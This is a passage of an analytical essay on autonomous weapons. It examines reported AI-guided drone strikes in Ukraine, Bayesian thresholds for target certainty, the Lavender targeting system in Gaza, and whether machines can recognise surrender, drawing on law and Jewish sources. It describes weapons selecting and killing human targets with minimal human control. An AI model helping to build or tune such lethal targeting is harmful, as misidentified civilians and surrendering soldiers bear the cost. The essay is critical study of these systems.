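The Kyiv Independent published her fuller assessment in October 2025. She said the software could identify a tank, a vehicle or a human, "but not more than that", and that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, was an unsolved problem. A woman in a red coat is probably easier to tell from a soldier than a Russian infantryman is from a Ukrainian one, but a recogniser that classified her correctly could still fail with a farmer in an old army jacket.

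Bondar also expected AI to play a mainly supporting role in the near future, but drones have become autonomous faster than that. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 report described Russian drones, launched 30 to 50 times a day, that reportedly selected their own targets without an operator's approval. By January 2026, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), both armies had drones that could fly, hunt and strike with little human control. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

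Practice is still mixed. Ukrainian soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (October 2026) said that people still make the decision to attack. In 2025, the Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones pick targets, because they spend too much time over Russian cities.

Her assessment of recognition has held up better. None of these reports describes software that separates soldiers from civilians. Russian military bloggers have claimed that some Ukrainian drones home in on faces and body heat, but Litnarovych notes that nobody has verified this. If it is true, the drones are only recognising human beings, since civilians have faces and body heat too. The armies seem to have gained autonomy mostly by giving drones targets that don't require them to make the distinction, or by ignoring it.

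### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), published the same day, reported two dead and nine wounded. Seven weeks later, Kramer reported in the New York Times that software had guided the drone (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

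The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. According to the Ukrainian experts and officials whom Kramer interviewed, its operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way in, hit a wall and blew up near people sheltering below.

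Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer sold by the American company Nvidia for a few hundred dollars. Its contents weren't encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code showing which types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. Propane tanks are the only type named in the published accounts, and it's unclear from them whether the software had also learned to attack vehicles or people. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the Russians had trained the software in virtual reality to track specific objects.

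Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team attribute the choice of target to software. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, sets out their reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. That makes a pilot on a radio link very unlikely. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but investigators would presumably have noticed the cable.

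The code is much stronger evidence that the software chose a target than the absence of a pilot or the presence of a minicomputer, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need to recognise propane tanks. Neither of the other two proves it, since an army can program a drone to hit fixed coordinates without a pilot, and a drone could use a minicomputer just to compare the ground with stored pictures. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

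Outsiders have confirmed less than the headlines suggest. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the modules from the reporters' photographs. Meduza points out that the published article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but that claim doesn't cover what this drone did in its last seconds.

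The drone probably carried software meant to pick its own aim point, but it is unclear whether the software had picked one before the drone hit the wall. People had already made the more important choice by sending the drone to that petrol station. Under the American definition, Russia could argue that the weapon was only semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected the station and the software just decided which part of it to hit.

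A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it might become a military objective if an army fuelled its vehicles there. None of the accounts mentions that happening here. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres, but they didn't know why. An engineer might choose propane tanks as test targets because they have a standard shape and don't move, but that has no bearing on whether an army may lawfully attack them.

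### The reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have used a fully autonomous weapon against people in 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test by a Ukrainian company. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) places the test around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten small drones flew to the front, cut their communications and switched to what the company called "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area for targets and attacked what they found.

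The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the company. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said that there was no video or other link to the drones, and that "everything it sees will be killed". He said that his company hadn't repeated the trial. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that drones with human pilots flew over the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that its autonomous drones had killed them.

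The evidence is weaker than in Zaporizhzhia. Nobody watched the attacks, and soldiers near Chasiv Yar were dying from many other causes. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and Bondar has warned that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in the Ukrainian drone business. But Kokhanovskyy was admitting to something Ukraine's rules appear to forbid. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed loosening the ban with companies. The test probably took place in some form, but the deaths are much less certain.

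Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is entirely accurate, it is no evidence that the software could distinguish soldiers from civilians. The company relied on location instead, assuming that anyone in the area was an enemy soldier. That may have been nearly true at the front line, but the drones would also have attacked a resident who had stayed behind, a medic or a man with his hands up. They might also have attacked a Ukrainian patrol that had strayed into the area. Finding two dead Russians doesn't show that nobody else was there. InternetUA notes that it's unclear how well the drones chose their targets compared with human pilots.

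### Wrong matches and unlawful targets

The Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, which is normally a lawful target, but its software lost track of the vehicle and the weapon hit a pile of debris instead. Labelling a Ukrainian soldier as Russian was the same sort of failure. An army may order attacks on enemy soldiers, but the software put the wrong man in that category. Engineers can work on such mistakes with better cameras and more varied pictures, and measure progress by counting the errors that remain.

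A machine can also correctly find a target that nobody should have given it. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was an ordinary civilian one, its propane tanks were an unlawful target before the drone took off. Near Chasiv Yar, killing a resident would have fitted the instruction to attack everything in the area. In both cases the mistake or crime is in the order and the target profile, so somebody has to check those separately from the software.

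The families' truck belongs with these cases, although the truck hunter's operators would not have meant to attack civilians. A commander who wants to spare civilians can try to write a better profile, but accurate recognition gives no protection against one who intends to hit civilian property. The immediate cause of the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia was poor flying, because the drone didn't get past a building. If it had flown better and recognised the propane tanks perfectly, it would have exploded against a petrol station's gas supply and might well have killed more people.

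## How certain the weapon must be before it strikes

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. This presumption covers an ordinary haulier's truck but not a tank.

### How much doubt is too much

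Neither article defines doubt. If any doubt at all were enough to rule out an attack, armies could hardly fight. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty comes close to that position, since it obliges planners to look for more information when they have even slight doubt. According to Sari, many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. He collects the looser standards that states have adopted in their military manuals.

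| State | Standard | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A person gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" | No |
| Norway | The target is "more likely than not" lawful | Yes, above 50% |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful | No |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, beyond "mere speculation" | No |

Only the Norwegian standard converts into a number. The French standard, "reasonable certainty", sounds well above 50%, but one officer could require 80% and another 99%, and both could cite their manual. The American standard concerns what an attacker believes. Since a drone has no beliefs, the standard would have to apply to the commander, who would need good grounds for thinking that whatever the drone struck would be a lawful target.

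Courts and experts have not given a figure either. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that an army needs well-based information before it treats a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and called the army's burden "heavy". The test in one expert manual is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. Sari thinks it is misguided to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk a mistake would create.

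The ICRC rejects reducing such judgements to numbers, and it may well be right about the law. But a weapon that fires whenever a score passes a threshold already relies on a number, so someone has to choose that threshold and should be able to defend it.

### Why a good detector still marks many civilians

Suppose a weapon watches a district with 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software marks 95% of the fighters and wrongly marks 2% of the civilians. These invented figures flatter present software, since there is no good evidence that any recogniser can separate fighters from civilians at all. The weapon would mark:

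- 0.95 × 20 = 19 fighters
- 0.02 × 980 = 19.6 civilians, or about 20

About 49% of the people the software marks are therefore fighters (19 of every 38.6). Striking everyone it marks would kill slightly more civilians than fighters, even though it marks nearly every fighter and only 2% of civilians. The software would fall just short of even the Norwegian standard.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of fighters among the people in view (the base rate), *s* the share of fighters that the software marks, and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

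P(fighter | marked) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

For a marked person to be 95% likely to be a fighter, the software could mark only one civilian for every 19 fighters. Marking one civilian in 980 is a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original rate. Engineers would need thousands of test cases to show that the software had achieved it. For 99% certainty, the rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

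The result also depends heavily on where the weapon is. The next table keeps the same software and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 adults | Chance that a marked person is a fighter | False-positive rate needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 92% | 1.25% |
| 900 | 99.8% | 45% |

Among 900 fighters and 100 civilians, even a terrible detector would be right most of the time. The company that reported the test near Chasiv Yar reasoned in much the same way when it assumed that anyone in the area was a Russian soldier. But each civilian still has a 2% chance of being marked by the better detector, or 45% by the terrible one, however many fighters are nearby.

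A commander therefore needs to know roughly what share of the people in the area are fighters. Without that figure, the commander can't work out how certain a match is, however carefully engineers have measured the software's accuracy. The share can change within hours, for example if a unit withdraws or residents come back for their belongings.

Checking twice would help a great deal if the checks were independent. If a second test with the same error rates examined everyone the first had marked, about 18 fighters and 0.4 civilians would remain, so about 98% of the people marked twice would be fighters. But a camera that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle will probably do so again a second later. An intercepted radio message would be a more useful second check, because whatever made the spade look like a rifle wouldn't affect it. This is a good reason to prefer independent types of information,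 as the Danish manual does.

### From probability to a decision to fire

Let *p* be the probability that a marked person is a fighter, *B* the gain from striking a fighter and *L* the loss from killing a civilian, with both measured in the same units. Count holding fire as zero. On average, a strike then gains *pB* and loses *(1 − p)L*, so it is worth making only if:

pB > (1 − p)L

Rearranging gives the threshold:

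p > L / (L + B)

If killing a civilian is as bad as striking a fighter is good, the threshold for striking is 50% certainty that the target is a fighter. The threshold rises to 95% if killing a civilian is 19 times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. Used as the only test, the Norwegian standard would imply that killing a civilian is no worse than failing to strike a fighter. The Norwegian manual was presumably not meant to imply that, and an attacker must in any case do everything feasible to verify the target first.

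The law gives no value for *L* or *B*. Even the rule of proportionality doesn't set how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. *B* also varies between fighters, since stopping a man about to fire a rocket into a town is worth far more than killing an army cook. The formula fits Sari's view that the required certainty should vary, but it doesn't give a programmer a value to enter.

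The formula also has a serious fault, because a large *B* makes the threshold very low. For a target worth nine times the loss of a civilian, it would permit a strike whenever the probability that he is a combatant is above 10%. Article 50(1) surely doesn't allow an army to kill someone who is probably a civilian just because he would be a valuable target if he were a combatant. A programmer would have to add a minimum probability below which the weapon never fires, and the national standards disagree about what it should be.

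The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and his own life may depend on the answer. A drone with fuel left can often circle and look again, and it has no crew to protect. Unless other troops are in danger, an army has a much weaker excuse for letting a drone fire when the target might be a civilian.

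### Lavender

The best-known attempt to score people as possible targets is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

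According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the software started with a small number of confirmed militants and scored everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely their data, such as phone locations, payments and family ties, resembled the militants' data. The army could then set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a target. No confirmed figure for the threshold is public.

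This method's starting data contain no confirmed civilians, so the army couldn't calculate a false-positive rate from them. To get one, it would have had to check a sample of people by some other means.

The 10% presumably means that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant, or about 3,700 out of 37,000. It can't mean that Lavender marked 10% of civilians, because Gaza had roughly 1.1 million adults and the list would have been much longer. Among that many adults, a false-positive rate of only about a third of 1% was enough to put 3,700 people on the list by mistake.

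Accuracy of 90% would meet the Norwegian standard on average, but the average includes people who barely passed the threshold as well as those with the highest scores. The officers also seem to have counted an error only when the person did not belong to a militant group. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a member whose job was not to fight would still be a civilian, so the share of unlawful targets could be higher than 10%.

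Checking a target's sex would catch a mistake only if the wrong person was a woman. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Abraham also reports that the army usually bombed these targets at home at night, with their families present. If a man was marked by mistake, the strike might kill a whole household for no military gain. That makes *L* larger, so the army should have demanded more certainty for these strikes, but by the officers' account it demanded very little.

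The Israeli military disputes most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* notes that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the statement describes what the directives required, while the officers described what people did.

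Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify the officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully verify them without access to the military's systems. Later work has added evidence but has not settled the figures. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers. But Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film is not fully independent confirmation.

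They also report that in many cases the person the army meant to kill was not in the house. This is a separate source of error that a membership score can't measure. If 90% of marked people were militants and 80% of them were at home when the bomb fell, only 72% of strikes would hit a militant.

The military rejected the film in October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denied letting AI select targets, and *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that it also complained about the witnesses. Software probably ranked people, and officers probably checked some of them very quickly, since several people with direct experience have described this. The 10% and 20-second figures are less certain because they come from unnamed officers, and the military has released no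 data that would confirm or correct them.

Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that human approval reveals very little when officers approve targets in seconds and by the thousand. He is a fierce critic of the war, but this point doesn't depend on his wider case. If an officer checks only the target's sex, the check adds almost nothing to *p*, and the software's threshold effectively decides who is attacked. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law requires an army to take all feasible precautions, so the army can't use a lack of time to verify targets as an excuse if its own choice of software caused it.

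### Two witnesses, and doubt about a life

Numbers 35:30 forbids executing a murderer on the word of one witness, and Deuteronomy 19:15 requires two or three witnesses to establish any offence. Later rabbis applied this rule very strictly. In a story in the Talmud, the sage Shimon ben Shetach sees one man chase another into a ruin, runs in after them, and finds the pursuer holding a bloody sword over the dying victim. He has no real doubt about what happened, but he can't have the man convicted, because no two witnesses saw the blow.

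Maimonides defended this rule in his *Book of Commandments* by arguing that if courts could execute people when guilt was almost certain, they would later do so when it was a little less certain, and eventually on a judge's guess. He thought it better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to kill one innocent person. In the formula, a ratio of a thousand to one gives a threshold of 99.9%, but Maimonides was arguing against using any such figure. His worry about drift applies well to Lavender, where the army could lengthen the list of targets by lowering the threshold.

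The rabbis also had a principle of leniency when a life is in doubt. It allows people to break the Sabbath to dig through rubble for someone who may not be there, and in court it protects the accused. The Talmud discusses a man who throws a stone into a group of nine Israelites and one gentile and kills an Israelite. Under that law, a court could execute him only if he had intended to kill an Israelite. Because the gentile had a fixed place in the group, the rabbis treat the odds as even, despite the nine-to-one majority, and spare the thrower. They would not let the make-up of a crowd decide whether a man should be executed, but the probability that a person marked by an autonomous weapon is a combatant depends partly on the make-up of the crowd around him.

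### The pursuer

The law of the pursuer, or *rodef*, allows anyone to kill, without a trial, a person who is chasing someone else to murder him, but only if nothing less will stop the pursuer. A rescuer who kills the pursuer when wounding him would have saved the victim is guilty of bloodshed. In the Talmud, Joab relies on this limit when he argues that Abner could have stopped Asahel by wounding him.

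A rescuer can't call two witnesses, so the rabbis had to decide what he should do in doubt. Their clearest answer concerns burglars. Exodus 22 allows a householder to kill a thief who breaks in, but not if "the sun has risen on him". The Talmud reads the sun as an image of clarity. A householder may kill an ordinary burglar unless it is as clear as the sun that the man means no harm, but if the burglar is his own father, he may not kill him unless it is equally clear that the father would kill. The rabbis based each presumption on how that kind of intruder usually behaves. They assumed that a father has mercy on his son and that a stranger who breaks in expects a fight.

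Court rules don't carry over directly to battle because a court already has the accused in custody. It can take days to question witnesses about something that has already happened, and if it acquits a guilty man, he is not usually about to kill anyone. A soldier has to judge what someone is now, or is about to do, and people may die if he waits. Courts also punish people for wrongdoing, whereas an enemy conscript may be a lawful target without having done anything wrong, so witnesses to a crime would be irrelevant. An army that needed two witnesses against each enemy soldier could not fight, and the biblical laws of war don't require them.

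The law of the pursuer is closer to battle because it concerns a present threat, but it applies to a particular person the rescuer has seen threatening someone. It would not cover a sleeping soldier, or a man whose phone records resemble a militant's. It also assumes that the rescuer can choose how much force to use. A bystander with a stick can aim for the pursuer's leg, but the truck-hunting drone has only an explosive charge, so it can either strike or hold fire.

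## Surrender, wounds and civilians who join the fighting

A soldier who is a lawful target when a drone first detects him may be protected a few seconds later because he has put his hands up or passed out from a wound. A civilian can lose protection just as quickly by joining the fight. Even a weapon that has correctly identified an enemy soldier has to keep checking what he is doing until it strikes.

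### Why there is no agreed sign of surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but it doesn't list any signs that count. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, explain that by custom soldiers on land usually lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while a tank crew might point the gun away and climb out. Aircrews have no accepted signal. Even on land the custom is loose. According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his hands while still carrying weapons.

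States disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, but Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States think it shows only a wish to negotiate. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers walked forward to accept what they took to be a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. The facts are disputed, but one group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, unaware of the flag, kept fighting. Even a weapon that recognised the flag perfectly would have had to determine which soldiers were surrendering.

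Any fixed sign would also be easy to fake. In Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to surrender and then opened fire on the US Marines who approached them. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who didn't behave correctly while surrendering.

### Laying down a rifle or raising it

The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands could look similar to one about to shoulder his weapon and attack once a sensor has reduced their movements to data. Suppose both men start with a rifle held across the chest, then shift their grip and bend a little. For perhaps half a second, almost nothing distinguishes them, until one puts his rifle on the ground and the other raises his to his shoulder.

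Software can follow movements like these if it has a clear enough picture. One free version of YOLOv8 marks 17 points on a person's body, including the wrists, elbows and shoulders. But on the cheap drone camera described earlier, a forearm and hand 45 centimetres long would span about 3 pixels at 50 metres and 14 at 10 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 10 metres in half a second, so it may be too late to turn away by the time its camera can follow the man's hands.

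The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge the context of such gestures. Its example doesn't quite prove that, because a person watching the same video would also have to wait to see where the rifle went. A person's main advantage is knowing things the video doesn't show, such as that the unit offered to surrender by radio an hour earlier.

Wounds are no easier for a weapon to interpret. In the ICRC's examples, a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to surrender and get medical help. But a sniper also lies still, and a man crawling towards the enemy may be attacking. A soldier with a bleeding leg who keeps firing is still a lawful target, so the weapon would have to detect the injury and establish that it had left the soldier unable to defend himself.

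Engineers are working on part of this problem for medical reasons. In the Triage Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. A medical robot can come close and take its time, and it does little harm if it wrongly classifies someone as hurt. A weapon would have to assess a man who may be hiding from it, and it could kill him if it wrongly classified him as unhurt.

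### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) assumes that autonomous weapons will be able to tell military from civilian objects in at least some settings, but argues that they may still fail to recognise surrender. A weapon could identify a soldier by finding a warm body next to something that reflects radar as a gun does, but it would also have to detect that he had dropped the gun, left cover and put his hands up. Signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon would then have to determine what he meant by these actions and whether he was pretending.

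Sparrow expected this to remain difficult for years and perhaps decades. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so it is now much easier for software to recognize what a soldier is doing, at least with a good camera at close range. His point about intentions has held up better, because a genuine surrender and a well-acted fake look the same.

He suggests three possible standards for how reliable a weapon must be: what soldiers actually achieve in battle, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or near perfection. Suppose soldiers in practice spare 80% of the people who try to surrender to them, and would spare 95% if they made every reasonable effort. A weapon that spared 90% would meet only the first standard. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to collect because people who die while trying to surrender often leave no witnesses on their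 own side.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to critics of these weapons, objects that reliability is not a simple measure because it depends on the setting and the user. Sparrow's argument partly allows for this. He says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if a person can see the possible targets at launch and the weapon strikes soon afterwards. His example is a torpedo, which may travel for up to forty minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, because whoever fired had checked the target. A weapon on a "long leash", such as the truck-hunting drone, searches for targets itself, possibly for hours, and nobody has checked whether the particular person it attacks has surrendered.

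### Can the weapon wait?

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that robots can be cautious because they don't need to protect themselves. Waiting works well in the case of the man with the rifle, because after a second or two he has either put it down or aimed it at the drone. If the drone waits too long, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

Waiting is less useful if a longer look won't reveal whether raised hands are a trick or why a man is lying still. Small drones also have little battery life, and one diving at its target may not be able to pull out. Sparrow adds that if a weapon spares everyone who signals surrender, enemy soldiers can signal whenever it appears and start fighting again once it leaves. Some might even have the right to, because a drone can't take prisoners, and he thinks soldiers whom nobody comes to collect may rejoin the war after a reasonable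 time. An army that kept losing targets this way would be tempted to make the weapon quicker to fire.

Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that as these weapons become more capable than soldiers, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be in the enemy's power, and so already out of the fight. They say each weapon will therefore probably need its own standard for when to spare someone. The weapon would have to judge whether a soldier could still resist it, which may be easier than reading his intentions. But soldiers do shoot down small drones with rifles and shotguns, and few armies would accept that attacking a soldier becomes unlawful because their weapon is too capable for him to resist.

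### Could states agree on a signal for machines?

States could also equip their forces with electronic beacons that send an agreed surrender signal, which a weapon could recognise much more easily than a gesture. Sparrow thinks it is plausible that ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles would carry them, doubtful that every infantry soldier would, and "wildly implausible" that militias would. A soldier may lose his beacon, or it may fail. An enemy could also jam the signal, or transmit it continuously from positions where troops were still fighting.

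The worst problem is how people without a beacon can surrender. If they can still do so by raising their hands, the weapon has to recognise raised hands, and the beacon hasn't solved the problem. If they can't, the weapon may kill an unarmed man standing in the open with his hands up, because he has no transmitter. Killing him would be very hard to reconcile with Article 41, which protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender.

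An agreed surrender gesture, such as kneeling for ten seconds with both hands on the head, would cost nothing. It would not protect people who had never heard of it or were too badly hurt to kneel. But Ukraine has shown that an army can teach its enemies a new way to surrender during a war.

### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

In September 2022 Ukraine launched "I Want to Live", a project through which Russian soldiers can arrange to surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte describe the procedure in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). A soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and waits for a small drone. When it arrives, he keeps it in view and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it towards Ukrainian troops while he follows. If the battery runs low, the drone leaves and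 he has to wait for another, according to the instruction video quoted in Schneier's *How to Surrender to a Drone* (2022). Jasutis and colleagues report that the project had received more than 4,000 requests by January 2023, but they don't say how many led to a completed surrender.

Other surrenders were improvised. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian conscript named Anitin followed a drone after its crew sent him instructions handwritten on ration packaging, according to DroneXL's *Drones of Mercy* (2023). Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* describes a soldier who saw an attack drone coming, threw away his weapon and signaled surrender. The pilot led him out of the trees, and a second drone took over watching him. Another crew had orders to attack a soldier in a basement. A first strike wounded him, and the crew then used a drone to capture him instead, according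 to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine’s 31st Brigade*.

Soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. During an assault in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, one robot exploded at a Russian position while others stayed back to observe. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two soldiers walked out, according to Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*. In October 2026 Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used remote-controlled robots behind Russian lines, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026).

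Without an operator, the robots in the Kharkiv assault would have had to:

- read the sign and connect it with people they couldn't yet see;
- stop an attack that was already under way and had been lawful until then;
- accept that the men leaving the trench were the ones who had written the sign;
- show them where to go;
- make sure that no other weapon attacked them on the way.

Reading the sign is probably the easiest of these tasks now, since language models that interpret pictures can read handwriting. Protecting the men afterwards may be the hardest. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how even a human drone crew would let other Ukrainian units know that these soldiers had surrendered. The drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar had cut their communications, so a drone that spared a man couldn't have signalled the other nine.

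These cases mostly come from videos that Ukrainian units chose to publish, so they show that soldiers can surrender to a remotely controlled machine, but not how often they try and fail. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a less clear case. A Russian soldier notices an attack drone when it is almost on top of him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run, and then the video cuts out. He may have been surrendering, or he may just have panicked. The law protects a surrendering soldier only if he doesn't try to escape, but running from an explosive drone is not necessarily running from capture. The drone's human pilot had very little time to decide whether the soldier was surrendering.

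Lawyers have also disputed whether anyone can surrender to an aircraft. During the war in Iraq, the crew of an American Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they couldn't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte reject such a blanket rule and argue that a Russian who follows a drone's directions is under its operator's control, much as if a lone infantryman were escorting him. That reasoning wouldn't cover a drone that can only search and explode. But Sparrow argues that a weapon must recognise surrender even if it can't take prisoners, and this seems right. Otherwise an army could buy weapons that can't take prisoners and so escape its duty to spare people who surrender.

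### Leaving no survivors

Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also forbids ordering this or threatening the enemy with it. The ICRC argues that using weapons that attack people but can't recognise a clear surrender or a disabling wound may break this rule, depending on the circumstances. It considers the danger greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, because the weapons would probably strike many people who were already out of the fight. This is one reason it wants a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

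The risk to a man who has surrendered can grow with the number of drones that find him. Suppose each drone has a 90% chance of recognising his surrender. If ten find him one after another and their errors are independent, his chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each drone is 99% reliable, it is about 90%. In practice the drones would probably run the same software, so their errors would not be independent. All ten might recognise one man's gesture and miss another's.

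Once a swarm has lost contact with its operators, nobody can call it off, and it may go on searching for targets for hours. An artillery shell can't recognise surrender either, and nobody thinks that firing artillery is in itself a denial of quarter, but gunners can stop before the next shell when the enemy raises a white flag.

Intention is a harder issue. Sparrow points out that a commander may sincerely wish his weapons were better at recognising surrender. Whether he breaks the rule depends on whether it only forbids him to deny quarter deliberately or also requires him to protect the opportunity to surrender. Armies don't normally have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, which supports the narrower reading. Even on that reading, the developer's account of the Chasiv Yar drones is troubling, because he said they would kill everything they saw.

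### Elisha's captives

The nearest Hebrew parallel is in 2 Kings 6. The king of Aram sends troops to seize the prophet Elisha, who asks God to blind them and then leads them into Samaria, the Israelite capital. When they can see again, the king of Israel asks whether he should kill them. Elisha forbids it and tells him to give them food and water and let them return to their master. The king holds a great feast for them and then sends them back (verses 21 to 23).

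Elisha's reason is ambiguous. In some translations he asks whether the king would kill men he had captured with his own sword and bow, which suggests that killing captives was wrong in general. In others he asks whether the king had captured these men with his sword and bow at all. That could mean the king had no right to kill them because he hadn't beaten them in battle, which would leave prisoners taken in battle unprotected.

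Elisha is also deciding a single case, and another prophet condemns mercy in a similar one. In 1 Kings 20, the defeated Aramean king's officers come to King Ahab of Israel with sackcloth round their waists and ropes on their heads, as clear a sign of surrender as any in the Hebrew Bible. Ahab spares their king. A prophet then tells Ahab that he will die for freeing a man whom God had condemned to *herem*. Moses likewise orders the killing of the captives from Midian. Elisha's order is good evidence that some Israelites thought it wrong to kill helpless enemies, but it can't support a general rule.

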